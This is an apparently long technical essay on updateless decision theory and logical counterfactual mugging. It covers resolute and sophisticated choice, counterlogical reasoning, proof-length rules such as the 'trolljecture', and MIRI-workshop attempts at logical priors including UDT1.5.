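Philosophers and economists have a related dispute about people who make several choices in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains it through Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. He predicts that if he is free when he hears them, he will want to stay on their island forever. A naive Ulysses sails past unrestrained, assuming he will stick to his plan. A sophisticated one works backwards from what he will want later and has his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute chooser sticks throughout to the plan that looked best at the start.

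According to the encyclopedia, resolute choice would not differ from sophisticated choice for Ulysses, because the song changes what he wants. In the mugging, the agent wants money throughout and only its knowledge changes, so the two approaches can differ.

| What the agent knows and can do | Sophisticated agent | Resolute agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears of the game before it knows the digit and can write a successor | Writes one that pays | Plans to pay, then pays | Pays |
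| Hears of the game before it knows the digit but cannot bind itself | Expects to refuse, then refuses | Plans to pay, then pays | Pays |
| First hears of the game once it knows the digit | Refuses | Has no plan to carry out | Pays |

The sophisticated agent that cannot bind itself expects to win nothing, while the resolute one expects $4,950. Beforehand, the sophisticated agent would pay up to $4,950 for a way to bind itself. The resolute agent gets the same result without paying, provided it can carry out its plan.

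*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, which he proposed in 1990 as a cooperative arrangement between a person's present and future selves. If the selves do not cooperate and each does what suits it at the time, the result is sophisticated choice. According to the paper, the fundamental problem with resolute choice is whether it is psychologically feasible. This problem matters less for a program that simply executes what its author wrote.

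The paper also suggests a shared goal for the selves, which is to avoid any strategy that another one beats in some case and at least equals in every other. Before the agent knows the digit, this goal rules out neither paying nor refusing, since paying is better if the digit is odd and refusing is better if it is even. Once the agent has computed that the digit is even, only that case is left, so the goal rules out paying. The selves can share this goal and still disagree about whether an odd digit is one of the cases.

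The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors sophisticated choice. It questions what it could mean to choose against one's own preferences for the sake of an old plan. Someone who cares about keeping plans should include that in the value of the outcomes. An agent that values keeping its plan at more than $100 should then pay, but it would be paying for its own integrity, not for a prize in an impossible world. The entry also suggests that defenders of resolute choice may have in mind later "choices" at which the agent is not really free. That describes P well if its author has written the payment into its code. The first premise of the successor argument applies the verdict on that program to an agent that can still either pay or refuse.

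*Between Sophistication and Resolution* (Rabinowicz 2020) defends an intermediate policy called wise choice. Sophisticated choice assumes separability, which means that what it is rational to do at a later stage depends only on what still lies ahead. Wise choice drops this assumption, so an agent can treat its earlier plan as relevant without having to follow it in every case.

Resolute choice and several related views don't help an agent that never made a plan, and no plan can allow for a game that nobody anticipated. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* raises this worry and finds the LessWrong view closer to the philosopher Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory. On that theory, an agent does what it would have bound itself to do, so it may have to pay $100 even though it never promised to.

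### Which premise each side denies

A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* held that a logical prior is very likely the right answer when deciding what AI to write, but that Wei Dai was asking the harder question of what decision theory to follow oneself. On this view, it is correct both to write a P that pays and to refuse to pay in P's position, because the two choices answer different questions.

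*Coherent Care* argues against this truce. It treats a decision problem as a test that puts a whole way of deciding through one or more situations and scores it. By that standard, agents that pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging do better on average. The essay adds that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice should not set some of them against others. An AI that writes a P that pays, but would itself refuse to pay, appears to have decisions that conflict in this way.

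The standard is harder to apply to a logical coin. Over many runs of the ordinary game, heads comes up about half the time and the payer gets rich. If every run uses the 10,000th digit of pi, which is 8, the payer loses $100 every time. Paying has the better average only if the scorer gives some weight to runs in which that digit is odd. *Coherent Care* accepts that an updateless agent needs a prior that the decision problem does not supply, treats this as a real drawback, and leaves open which mathematical truths the prior should include.

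Armstrong therefore denies the first premise, but only for agents that had no chance to commit before learning the answer. Defenders of sophisticated choice deny it for any agent that is still free to choose when payment is due. The commenter who distinguished computing from observing can accept the first premise for coins and deny it for digits. Nesov's early objection was to the third premise, because he wanted P to act on the digit. Those who would pay accept all four premises, so they must give some weight to a world they have proved impossible.

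## What would the other party do if the mathematics were different?

Giving weight to an impossible world is useful only if there is some fact about what happens there. Omega needs to know whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even. The paperclip maximizer needs to know whether the staples maximizer would have handed over its universe. Both questions are counterlogical, meaning they are about what would happen if a false mathematical statement were true.

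People answer some questions of this kind without difficulty. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein point out that one can easily imagine the internet's cryptography failing if P equalled NP, and that this would still seem right after a proof that P does not equal NP. After such a proof, though, it would be formally true both that the cryptography would fail if P equalled NP and that it would not, because a falsehood implies anything. A usable account of counterlogicals has to prefer one of these answers to the other.

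### Editing the program

Nesov's proposal to edit the agent's code is easiest to follow in a short program. The agent that has resolved to pay only if the 10,001st digit is odd runs this line, with n set to 10,001:

```
if Is_Odd(Pi(n)) then Give("$100")
```

Omega replaces the test with the value it would have if the digit were even:

```
if false then Give("$100")
```

The edited program never pays, and the edit involves no contradiction. Omega writes a different program, which an ordinary computer can run, and looks at the output. It does not keep the definition of pi and insist on a wrong digit, so nobody has to reason inside an impossible world. But the result is only useful if the edited program is a fair stand-in for the original.

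A coin toss is easy to edit because its result reaches the agent as a single input. But the agent can calculate a digit of pi itself, perhaps in several places, and Nesov noted that the calculation might be in machine code with no recognisable expression for it. A program might, for example, calculate the digit by two methods and refuse to act if they disagree. If Omega edits only one, it learns how the agent reacts to a faulty calculation. To edit both, Omega has to recognise that the second method calculates the same digit. Running it and getting "odd" isn't enough, since many unrelated calculations also give "odd".

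Nesov thought that the meaning of the question determines what to edit. When an agent considers what it would do if the digit were even, it is thinking about whatever part of itself supplies the answer. This is plausible for an agent that has never thought about the digit, because everything it knows about the answer then comes from one calculation. But Omega could not apply this as a procedure to an arbitrary program.

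A commenter asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies in decimal, column by column, gets 38. A computer that multiplies in binary adds 1101 and 11010 and still gets 39, because it never multiplies 3 by 3. Nesov asked in reply, "Which 3*3?", because he thought the question made sense only for a particular system in which that fact has a location. On this view, two staples maximizers with the same goals but different arithmetic routines could respond differently to the same false supposition.

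### Does the answer depend on the predictor?

Another commenter under Nesov's post asked whether he would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi. In that case, Omega would have to work out what he would do if 0 were odd. The commenter concluded that such questions have no objective answer, even for the digit of pi. Omega's answer depends on its design, and an agent that knew the design would rewrite itself to get the verdict it wanted.

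If that is right, no decision procedure can be reflectively consistent across all such games. Suppose an agent calculates the digit twice but uses only the first result, paying if it is even. One Omega edits the first calculation and finds that the agent pays. Another edits only the second, finds that the agent still acts on an odd digit, and withholds the prize. An agent that expected to meet the Omega that edits the second calculation would want to rewrite itself to use the second result, and would want to change back if it expected the other Omega. A program that pays without calculating anything would satisfy both, but yet another Omega might pay nothing to programs that contain no calculation to edit. For any program, someone could design an Omega that misjudges it and would reward a rewritten version.

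One could make a similar complaint about ordinary coins, since a predictor might dislike agents written in a certain style. Such predictors are usually set aside as unfair because they reward the code instead of the behaviour. That distinction is clear for a coin, because there is a fact about what the program does when it sees tails, but with a counterlogical nobody can say what the behaviour is until someone has chosen a method for determining it. An agent could still be reflectively consistent across all games in which Omega uses one agreed method, but this is a weaker property than the successor argument seemed to establish.

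The same difficulty came up in an exchange on LessWrong in 2025. One participant thought the agent should obviously pay if Omega edits the agent's knowledge of the digit, and everything that depends on it, in a causal graph of the agent's mind. Another asked for an algorithm that would turn an arbitrary mind into such a graph, and suggested trying it on a simple one such as GPT-2, an early language model. Whatever GPT-2 knows about pi is spread over a huge number of numerical weights, not stored in a line of code.

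The second participant suspected that there is no unique way to draw the graph. An agent might then have to consider whether it could trick Omega's method, or whether it was worth turning itself into something the method could handle. The first agreed that it depends on what Omega does and said they had not tried to formalise the proposal. They suggested treating the agent's mathematical beliefs as inputs, so that Omega could, for example, change the agent's memories until it remembered that pi had always started with 3.15. That would be clear enough for an agent built with a separate list of beliefs, but GPT-2 was a good challenge because it wasn't built that way.

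### Telling the agent the wrong digit

Omega can avoid editing by telling the agent that the digit is even and observing what the agent does. This always gives a definite result, but the result is useful to Omega only as long as the agent believes the message.

Martín Soto's draft report *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* (2023), quoted in a comment on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, explains that an agent falsely told that a digit is even, unlike one told the wrong result of a coin toss, can calculate the digit, find that it is odd, and perhaps conclude that it is in a simulation. To prevent this, Omega would also have to falsify the calculation, which again requires editing the agent's code. Soto sees no principled way to identify which part of the agent's thinking has to change.

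Another commenter doubted that this was more than a technical problem. They argued that some part of the agent obviously computes the parity, so talking about changing that part is meaningful even if nobody knows how to find it. The reply was that other agents may inspect these internal details when they decide whether to cooperate. This seems right for a trade, because each side has to predict the other, and a party that can't carry out the edit can't make the prediction.

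Omega could instead suppose that the agent's calculator malfunctions and shows an even digit. But an agent that takes this possibility seriously has to doubt its own reasoning. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that will almost certainly take the worse of two actions, and will take the better one only if cosmic rays disturb its circuits. If we suppose that it takes the better action, it will infer that it has been damaged and pay a large sum to be reset. In the same way, an agent that calculates a digit of pi and has reason to distrust the result may refuse to pay anyone until it has been repaired. Omega would then not learn how a sound agent would act, which is what it wanted to know. Telling the agent the digit works best when the agent has no time to check it, but then the digit hardly differs from a coin flip.

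### Going by the shorter proof

A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that Omega compare proofs of what the agent would do and accept the conclusion with the much shorter proof. This doesn't require anyone to find the calculation in the agent's code. Suppose an agent would pay if the millionth digit of pi were even. The digit is actually odd, so "If the digit is even, the agent pays" and "If the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both theorems. One can prove the first by reading the agent's program and substituting an even digit wherever the program uses the digit. Proving the second requires calculating the real digit, deriving a contradiction, and deriving a refusal from that. The first proof is much shorter, so Omega should conclude that the agent would pay.

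A later version of the rule adds the false statement to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If the enlarged theory proves in a few steps that the agent takes some action, and refuting the false statement takes far more steps, the agent counts as taking that action. The rule can't give two different answers, because a proof that the agent pays and a proof that it refuses would together refute the false statement in roughly as many steps as the two proofs combined. They therefore can't both be far shorter than the shortest refutation. The rule also applies to all calculators at once, inside the agent or outside it, so an agent that calculates the digit twice causes no trouble, provided a short proof shows that both routines calculate the same digit.

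All of this depends on the refutation being long. One reader asked why an agent should lose the prize just because the digit has a short proof. The reply was that perhaps a logical coin has to be harder to prove than simple facts about the agent, since nobody would have committed in advance to paying if 1 = 1. That is reasonable for 1 = 1, but it may not cover the cases people actually discuss. A laptop can calculate 10,000 digits of pi in a fraction of a second, and a proof that traces this calculation step by step may well be shorter than one that traces a sophisticated agent's deliberations. The rule could then fail for the digit in Nesov's original game, and a simple agent might win the prize while an equally willing but more complicated one got nothing.

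At a MIRI workshop, Scott Garrabrant turned the idea into an informal conjecture that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "not A", then B is what would really have happened had A been true. The participants doubted it but struggled to find a counterexample and began to call it the "trolljecture".

Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample, which *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents in a simplified form. An agent can take action 1, which yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, or action 2, which yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that action 1 yields 10.

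Peano arithmetic is consistent, so one would expect action 1 to yield 10. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The agent finds no proof and takes action 2. Peano arithmetic does, however, prove that action 1 would yield 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Given how its program works, it must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10.
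2. Peano arithmetic can also verify that the search succeeded, so it proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.
3. The agent gets 10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, and action 1 yields 0.

Each step is valid, but the conclusion is bizarre because it implies that arithmetic would have been inconsistent if the agent had chosen differently. Limiting the length of the proofs the agent searches doesn't help. The argument for 0 stays short, while every proof of 10 must be longer than the limit, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

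The post attributes the error to reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause. The agent's action depends on the result of its search, so supposing a different action shouldn't change that result. When people edit a causal graph, they prevent such inferences by cutting the links from an event to its causes, but proof length has no equivalent of this cut. This is a serious defect for a trade, because an agent considering what would follow if it paid might deduce some strange piece of mathematics that would have made it pay, and then count the benefits of that mathematics as reasons to pay.

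*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the rule by comparing the shortest proof of a statement with the shortest proof of its negation. The statement's score is the length of the negation's proof divided by the combined length of both proofs. If the statement takes 100 steps to prove and its negation takes 9,900, the statement scores 0.99. The post also adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom. In Eisenstat's example, there is then a short proof that action 1 yields 10, based on reading the program, while a proof that it yields 0 has to use Gödel's theorem. The statement that action 1 yields 10 therefore correctly gets the higher score. According to a note at the top of the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

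The scores also show why easily refuted suppositions are uninformative. If three steps are enough to derive a contradiction, every statement has a proof only slightly longer, and none can score much above 0.75. According to the post, this is partly reasonable. A mathematician can say a lot about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but very little about what it would be like if a trivial sum came out differently. However, mathematicians once worked sensibly with a version of set theory that led to a contradiction in a few lines, because they had not yet noticed Russell's paradox. Their reasoning depended on what they had noticed, which proof length doesn't measure.

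Ignoring proof length is no better. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt to score theories by how many randomly chosen tests of consistency they pass. B would then count as a consequence of A if the best theory containing both scored as well as the best theory containing A. But Peano arithmetic remains consistent if we add either the statement that it is consistent or the statement that it isn't, so both would count as consequences. The workshop participants went back to proof lengths and used them to define probabilities over random proofs.

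### Ordinary choices raise the same question

Despite these failures, Soares and Fallenstein give a reason not to dismiss counterlogicals as meaningless too quickly, along with any trade that needs them. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, and which one it takes follows from its code. Asking what would happen if it took another action means supposing something mathematically false about its output. An agent that knew its own program would therefore seem to need counterpossible reasoning for every choice it makes, including choices that don't involve a digit of pi.

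One proposed way to make this reasoning precise is to use a graph. Suppose two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In a causal graph, changing one program's action does not affect the other's. If the other program cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so each program defects. In a logical graph, both actions depend on a single node that represents the shared program's output. Setting that node to "cooperate" gives each program 2, and setting it to "defect" gives each 1, so both cooperate.

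Drawing such a graph is harder than reading one. Someone has to recognise that two physical machines run the same program, even if one version is in an unfamiliar programming language. An opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise needs its own connection to the node. There is also no known rule for how a change in one logical fact should affect others. This is a particular problem for Wei Dai's example, where the graph would need a node for the parity of the millionth digit of pi, with arrows to both maximizers' calculators. But the parity is also connected to the value of pi, and so to the circumference of every circle. The graph method doesn't determine which of these connections to cut.

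Soares and Fallenstein's other approach searches for proofs. It starts with the best possible outcome and checks whether Peano arithmetic can prove that any action leads to it. If there is no such proof, it moves on to the next best outcome. In the game between identical programs, neither action provably leads to an outcome of 3, but cooperating provably leads to 2, so the procedure selects cooperation. Nobody has to locate the copies of the program, since the proof does that implicitly. The procedure is meant to define the best action rather than find it in practice, so it assumes an idealised device that can determine whether a proof exists.

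The procedure can still go wrong in a simple case. Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the procedure is asked which action would be best for a program that always outputs Low. Peano arithmetic proves that this program doesn't output Medium, so it also proves "if the program outputs Medium, the outcome is 3", since an implication with a false first part is always true. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it finds this proof and recommends Medium, which would actually yield 2. Proofs that rely on an action not happening, rather than on what it would lead to, are called spurious.

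In the comments on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a reader argues that spurious proofs arise simply because people use logical implication in place of a counterfactual conditional ("what would happen if") so that they can reuse existing proof systems. This diagnosis is fair, but it doesn't define the counterfactual conditional they should use instead.

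The procedure is safer when it evaluates its own actions. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that the procedure would not select some action. There would then be a spurious proof that this action leads to the best outcome, and the procedure would select either this action, contradicting what Peano arithmetic had proved, or another action proved to lead to the best outcome. So either the procedure selects an action that really does lead to the best outcome, or Peano arithmetic can't rule out any of its actions and every proof the procedure finds is genuine.

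A digit of pi has no such protection. Peano arithmetic proves that the millionth digit is odd whatever the agent does, so it also proves both that the staples maximizer would hand over its universe if the digit were even and that it would keep it. An agent might therefore have a good method for comparing its own actions but none for predicting a partner in an impossible world. In the 2025 exchange, one participant drew a similar contrast but explained it by claiming that a program can never prove its own output. Another replied that some programs can. By Löb's theorem, if a program can prove that it will output A whenever it finds a proof that it outputs A, it will find such a proof. The protection therefore depends on how the agent is designed to use its proofs.

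Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, doubts that ordinary choices need counterpossibles as often as this suggests. Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its own decision procedure. Most agents don't know exactly which procedure they follow, so they can ask what would happen if their procedure, whichever it is, recommended something else. This is an ordinary possibility, because they might have followed a different procedure. Only an agent that is certain of its own program has to suppose that a particular mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. An artificial agent that can read its source code may have that certainty, but a person rarely does.

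This solution doesn't work for the digit, because "the millionth digit of pi" refers to the same digit in every possible world, while "the agent's procedure" can refer to different programs in different worlds. One could instead refer to "the digit that the agent's calculator shows", which could have been different, but that brings back the problem of the malfunctioning calculator.

For the cases that remain, Kocurek suggests understanding a counterpossible as a change in what words mean. To decide what would happen if a false statement were true, a reasoner considers other interpretations that make the statement true and checks what else is true under them. This can make some answers definite. For instance, no method can decide which logical formulas are valid, but computability theorists accept that such a method would also let one decide which programs eventually stop, and deny that it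 would let one decide every truth of arithmetic. They agree on how to interpret the supposition. They imagine a machine that can consult a black box to learn whether a formula is valid, and ask what else the machine could do. Nesov's edit treats the digit of pi in much the same way, as an answer supplied from outside.

Kocurek accepts that only some interpretations are reasonable and that the choice depends on context. He suspects that no single ordering of impossible worlds suits every purpose, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which orderings work best in typical situations. That may be enough for an agent reasoning alone, but the paperclip maximizer and the staples maximizer each have to predict what the other would do in a world that the other considers actual. If they learned different ways of interpreting "the digit is even", each could follow its own method correctly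 and still be wrong about whether the other would keep the deal.

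## How much weight should the impossible world get?

Even if everyone agreed on what the other party would do if the mathematics were different, an agent would still have to decide how much weight to give it. When the question is whether a digit of pi is odd or even, the usual answer is one half, since nobody has a reason to expect one more than the other. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* (Garrabrant, 2016) uses a number for which one half is a bad guess, and stakes at which the guess matters.

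Omega calculates the first digit of a tower of five 2s. The tower equals 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits, and the agent already knows that it starts with a 2. If the first digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $10. If the digit is odd, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid had it been even, and gives the agent $9 if so.

With equal weights on odd and even, a policy of paying is worth

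0.5 × $9 − 0.5 × $10 = −$0.50,

so the agent should refuse. But the first digits of large numbers are not spread evenly. By Benford's law, which many sequences of numbers obey, the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). That gives 30.1% for a 1 and only 4.6% for a 9. For the four even digits together it gives

log₁₀(3/2) + log₁₀(5/4) + log₁₀(7/6) + log₁₀(9/8) ≈ 0.3911,

which leaves 0.6089 for the odd ones. Paying is now worth 0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10, or about $1.57, and the agent should pay. The two sides balance when the probability of an odd digit is 10/19, or about 52.6%.

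Telling an ignorant agent to treat all possibilities alike doesn't help, because the result depends on which possibilities it counts. The agent refuses to pay if it gives equal weight to the two parities, but paying is worth about 56 cents if it gives equal weight to the nine possible first digits, five of which are odd.

### Neither world contains the weight

Before the agent can weigh the two worlds, it has to suppose that the digit is odd and check that Omega would still be running the same game, since Omega might not exist in that world. If Omega does exist there, it has to suppose that the digit is even. If the two suppositions undo each other, Omega examines the actual world, and the agent knows that it loses $10 or nothing if the digit is even and gains $9 or nothing if it is odd.

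Garrabrant argues that the agent still can't say what to do. The digit is certainly even in the even world and certainly odd in the odd world, so neither world contains a fact about how much the other should matter. The agent must also suppose that it doesn't know the first digit, and ask what probability it would then give to each parity.

An agent can be ignorant of the answer in several ways, and they lead to different decisions. Anyone with a good table of logarithms can multiply 65,536 by log₁₀ 2 and get 19,728.3018, which means that the number has the same leading digits as 10^0.3018, or about 2.004. An agent that forgets only the answer will therefore recalculate it within a minute and refuse. If it also forgets this method but remembers Benford's law, it pays. If it forgets Benford's law too and assumes even odds, it refuses.

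Benford's odds are at least a good guess for someone who cannot do the calculation. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) use a sequence of powers of 3 that grows so fast that its second member is 7,625,597,484,987 and its third is a power tower of that many 3s. Nobody will probably ever know the first digit of the third member, and they argue that the only reasonable probability for its being a 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. The first digits of the powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, but this sequence includes only a few of those powers, so one must also assume that it has no pattern that would let someone quickly make a better guess.

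A program could pass the Benford test by having the answer, 0.30103, written into it. The algorithm in "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" instead looks for a simple class of statements that includes the new one, counts how many members of the class have turned out true so far, and checks that no simple rule splits the class into parts where statements are true at different rates. A weight can therefore rest on evidence, but that evidence consists of other mathematics the algorithm has already worked out, and an agent pretending to be ignorant must decide whether to keep it.

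### Asking how Omega chose the question

One reader of Garrabrant's post wanted to ask why Omega used this particular number instead of reasoning about the impossible world. If Omega always uses towers of exponents, Benford's law applies. If it might have used a digit of pi instead, the agent should also give some weight to even odds. With Garrabrant's stakes, paying is then worthwhile if the agent thinks there was at least a 24% chance that Omega would use a tower.

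Two participants had a similar exchange under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. One argued that an agent must consider how Omega chose its question, which it could ignore if Omega had tossed a quantum coin. He proposed that Omega toss a coin to decide whether the agent wins on odd or on even. The other asked about an Omega that rewards the agent if a certain digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, and that chose those numbers because of people's ten fingers and the positions of letters in the alphabet. The first replied that if he could verify that this was the only reason for the choice, he would treat the event as random with a probability of 0.3.

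The coin does settle the weight. Whatever the first digit of the tower is, the agent then wins with probability one half, and at Garrabrant's stakes it should refuse. But the coin, like a randomly chosen digit position, settles the weight by making the winner logically possible. When also asked about a world in which Omega is hard-coded to use the millionth digit of pi, the first participant replied that he would need to know where that world came from, or at least have a probability distribution over its origins. If there is no such account of its origins, the agent needs weights for the mathematics itself.

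### Three attempts at a logical prior

Such a set of weights is the logical prior that an agent would have to keep forever, according to the successor argument. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* takes this to mean that a good decision theory should leave certain things uncalculated and rely on weights inherited from creators who lacked the power to calculate those things. It then discusses what sort of mathematical object could supply the weights. Most of the ideas came from Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano, two researchers at the September 2013 workshop.

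*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016) points out that a probability distribution over consistent theories can't express uncertainty about the digits of pi, because all such theories that can define pi agree on them. The workshop therefore looked for a distribution that also includes inconsistent theories whose inconsistency is hard to notice.

The first attempt adapted an existing method for generating consistent theories at random. The method starts with an empty theory and goes through all possible axioms in turn. If the theory so far neither proves nor refutes an axiom, the method adds either the axiom or its negation at random. The participants replaced consistency with "local consistency", meaning that a theory has no *short* proof of a contradiction. This could allow a theory that includes a wrong digit of pi.

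This can get stuck. Suppose "short" means at most 100 steps, and the next axiom is A. Adding A to the theory might lead to a contradiction in 80 steps, and adding its negation might lead to one in 90. Combining the two arguments refutes the original theory, but takes about 170 steps, so the theory passed the 100-step test and now can't be extended either way. Requiring full consistency would prevent this, because a theory that is inconsistent with both A and its negation is already inconsistent. The participants considered adjusting the earlier probabilities, but gave up on the idea because the probability of a statement might then swing back and forth forever.

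The second attempt was the scheme that scores theories by random tests of consistency. Its advantage as a prior is that a wrong digit of pi slightly lowers a theory's score without excluding the theory. The participants dropped the scheme because, when applied to counterlogicals, it made both the consistency and the inconsistency of Peano arithmetic follow from Peano arithmetic.

The third attempt used random proofs instead of theories that pass tests. The method generates proofs at random in some theory, with longer proofs less likely, and throws out the invalid ones. Each remaining proof that X implies Y is an arrow from X to Y. To find what an action would lead to, the method looks only at arrows from "the agent takes this action" to statements about the payoff. The probability of a particular payoff is the share of these arrows that end at it.

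Because only the relative chances of the proofs matter, the method also works for problems in which every proof is long. Suppose each extra step halves the chance of generating a proof. If there is a natural 20-step proof that paying costs $10, and the only rival is a spurious 30-step proof that paying earns the agent a fortune, the natural conclusion gets about 99.9% of the probability.

Sampling proofs doesn't require the theory to be consistent. We can add "the billionth digit of pi is even" to Peano arithmetic and sample proofs as before. If the digit is odd, this theory eventually proves everything, but proofs that go through the contradiction are very long, so they are rarely sampled. We then do the same with "the billionth digit of pi is odd", give each theory a weight, and combine the results. Finitely many sampled proofs are enough for any desired accuracy. Sampling more proofs improves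 the estimate of fixed probabilities and doesn't push the false theory's weight towards zero.

### The algorithm called UDT1.5

An agent that chose its action this way would still behave oddly. Suppose it cared equally about the theory in which the digit is even and the one in which it is odd. Because it chooses only between "accept" and "refuse", it would accept a favourable bet on the digit straight away, even though it could calculate the digit first and accept only if it would win.

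The solution came from an older proposal of Wei Dai's, reprinted in *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*. It concerns a Prisoner's Dilemma between two updateless agents, one of which has far more time to think. The slower agent decides first, and the faster one simulates it to learn its decision, then defects. Wei Dai suggested that, instead of choosing between cooperating and defecting, the slower agent should turn itself into a program that cooperates only if both agents have become that same program by a deadline. His UDT2 chooses which program to become and how long to think before becoming it.

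The workshop's algorithm borrows the choice of a program and leaves out the timing. Slepnev called it UDT1.5, to avoid using up a whole version number on something that might turn out to be wrong. It works as follows:

1. The agent has a utility function and a weighted list of theories, some of them inconsistent.
2. It searches for a program B for which "the agent runs B" leads to a high expected utility, using the probabilities from random proofs.
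3. It runs B and does whatever B outputs. If the agent has made an observation, it passes this to B.

The table applies this to Garrabrant's stakes. In the plain bet, the agent wins $9 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. The last column uses Benford's weights.

| Game | Program | Digit even (true) | Digit odd (impossible) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bet | Accept | −$10 | $9 | $1.57 |
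| Plain bet | Calculate, accept only if odd | $0 | $9 | $5.48 |
| Mugging | Pay if asked | −$10 | $9 | $1.57 |
| Mugging | Calculate, refuse if even | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the plain bet, the theory that assumes an odd digit has a short proof that the calculator will show one. The calculating program therefore wins $9 in that theory and avoids the loss in the other. The agent runs it, finds that the digit is even, and declines the bet. In the mugging, the same program would refuse to pay after seeing an even digit, so Omega would pay it nothing in the odd world. The agent therefore runs the program that pays.

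This makes it less strange to say that an agent should keep its logical prior forever. The weights stay at 39% and 61% even after the agent learns that the digit is 2, but in a plain bet it behaves exactly as if it had updated on the answer. It acts differently only where its payoff depends on what it would have done had the answer been different. With even odds, the agent would refuse the mugging, and calculating before the plain bet would be worth $4.50.

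### What the construction leaves open

The weights in the table came from Benford's law, not the algorithm. UDT1.5 needs a weight for every theory as an input, and the notes claim success only "given a suitable prior". So the workshop worked out how an agent could use weights on impossible worlds, but not what those weights should be.

As defined, the algorithm doesn't preserve the weights it is given. It picks a theory at random, samples a proof, and keeps the result only if the proof is about the payoff of B. A theory in which such proofs are longer produces fewer of them, so it counts for less. Suppose again that each extra step halves the chance of a proof, and that only the shortest proof in each theory counts. If the proof for the odd world is one step longer than the proof for the even world, the odd world's share falls from 61% to 44%, and the agent refuses to pay. The odd world might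 well need the longer proof, since that proof has to cover Omega's prediction as well as the agent's action. The obvious fix is to calculate the probabilities within each theory first and then combine them.

The construction also works best when the contradiction takes a long proof to reach. If the agent can find the first digit with a few lines of logarithms, the odd theory proves that the calculator will show a 2 almost as quickly as it proves that the calculator will show an odd digit. Its conclusions about any program that calculates then contradict each other.

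*Naturalistic Logical Updates*, a 2016 follow-up, replaced the workshop's prior with one whose properties are better understood. The new prior also builds theories from random sentences, but checks them only for consistency in a logic of provability. That logic treats a statement about pi as a single unit, without analyzing its content, so a theory can include either parity. A computer can always carry out the check, and a consistent theory can always accept at least one of a sentence and its negation, so the process can't get stuck as the first attempt did.

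An agent with the new prior learns from a proof by conditioning on the fact that the statement is provable. It can therefore treat another computer's proof like its own, provided it knows that the computer uses the same logic. When links to impossible worlds are negligible, the agent should act much like one that simply updates on theorems, which is what one wants for everyday arithmetic. But the post doesn't show that the probabilities converge to anything coherent as the agent learns more. The construction also contains nothing that would lead the agent to 39% for Garrabrant's digit, since a statement's initial weight depends on how often the random process happens to pick it. Slepnev welcomed the attempt and said he was not too attached to his own prior.

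In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen asks for what he calls a thin logical prior. It must not absorb new mathematical facts merely because the agent computes it more precisely, but it must contain enough information to predict the consequences of different policies, and it must let the agent benefit from later calculations. These requirements are in tension because predicting a policy's consequences takes some mathematics. He allows the prior to contain some mathematical facts from the start, though the agent then won't pay in muggings based on those facts. *Logical Induction* (2016) provides well-behaved probabilities for unproved statements, but these keep absorbing facts as the algorithm runs.

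He contrasts a thin prior with a "small" one, a limited state of belief that the agent computes once and uses to decide what to compute next. UDT1.5, which picks a program and hands control to it, looks rather like this. Such an agent is stable only in a trivial sense, since all anyone can say is that it does whatever looked best at one particular moment.

### Caring about statements or about structures

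A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* thought the whole project contained a type error, because statements belong to an agent's map of the world, and an agent should care about what they describe, such as physical worlds or abstract mathematical structures. On this view, an agent might have a prior over structures but not over statements.

This is a serious objection to trading with an impossible partner, because a false statement about a digit of pi describes no structure at all. By contrast, the statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent is presumably false, but Peano arithmetic can't refute it, and it holds in some unusual number systems that satisfy all the axioms. An agent could care about those systems. But Peano arithmetic refutes every wrong digit of pi, so no number system that satisfies the axioms contains one. Before an agent computes the digit,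 its weights can express doubt about which statement describes the real structure. Once it has computed the digit, an agent that cares only about structures has nothing to care about in the impossible world, so it refuses to trade.

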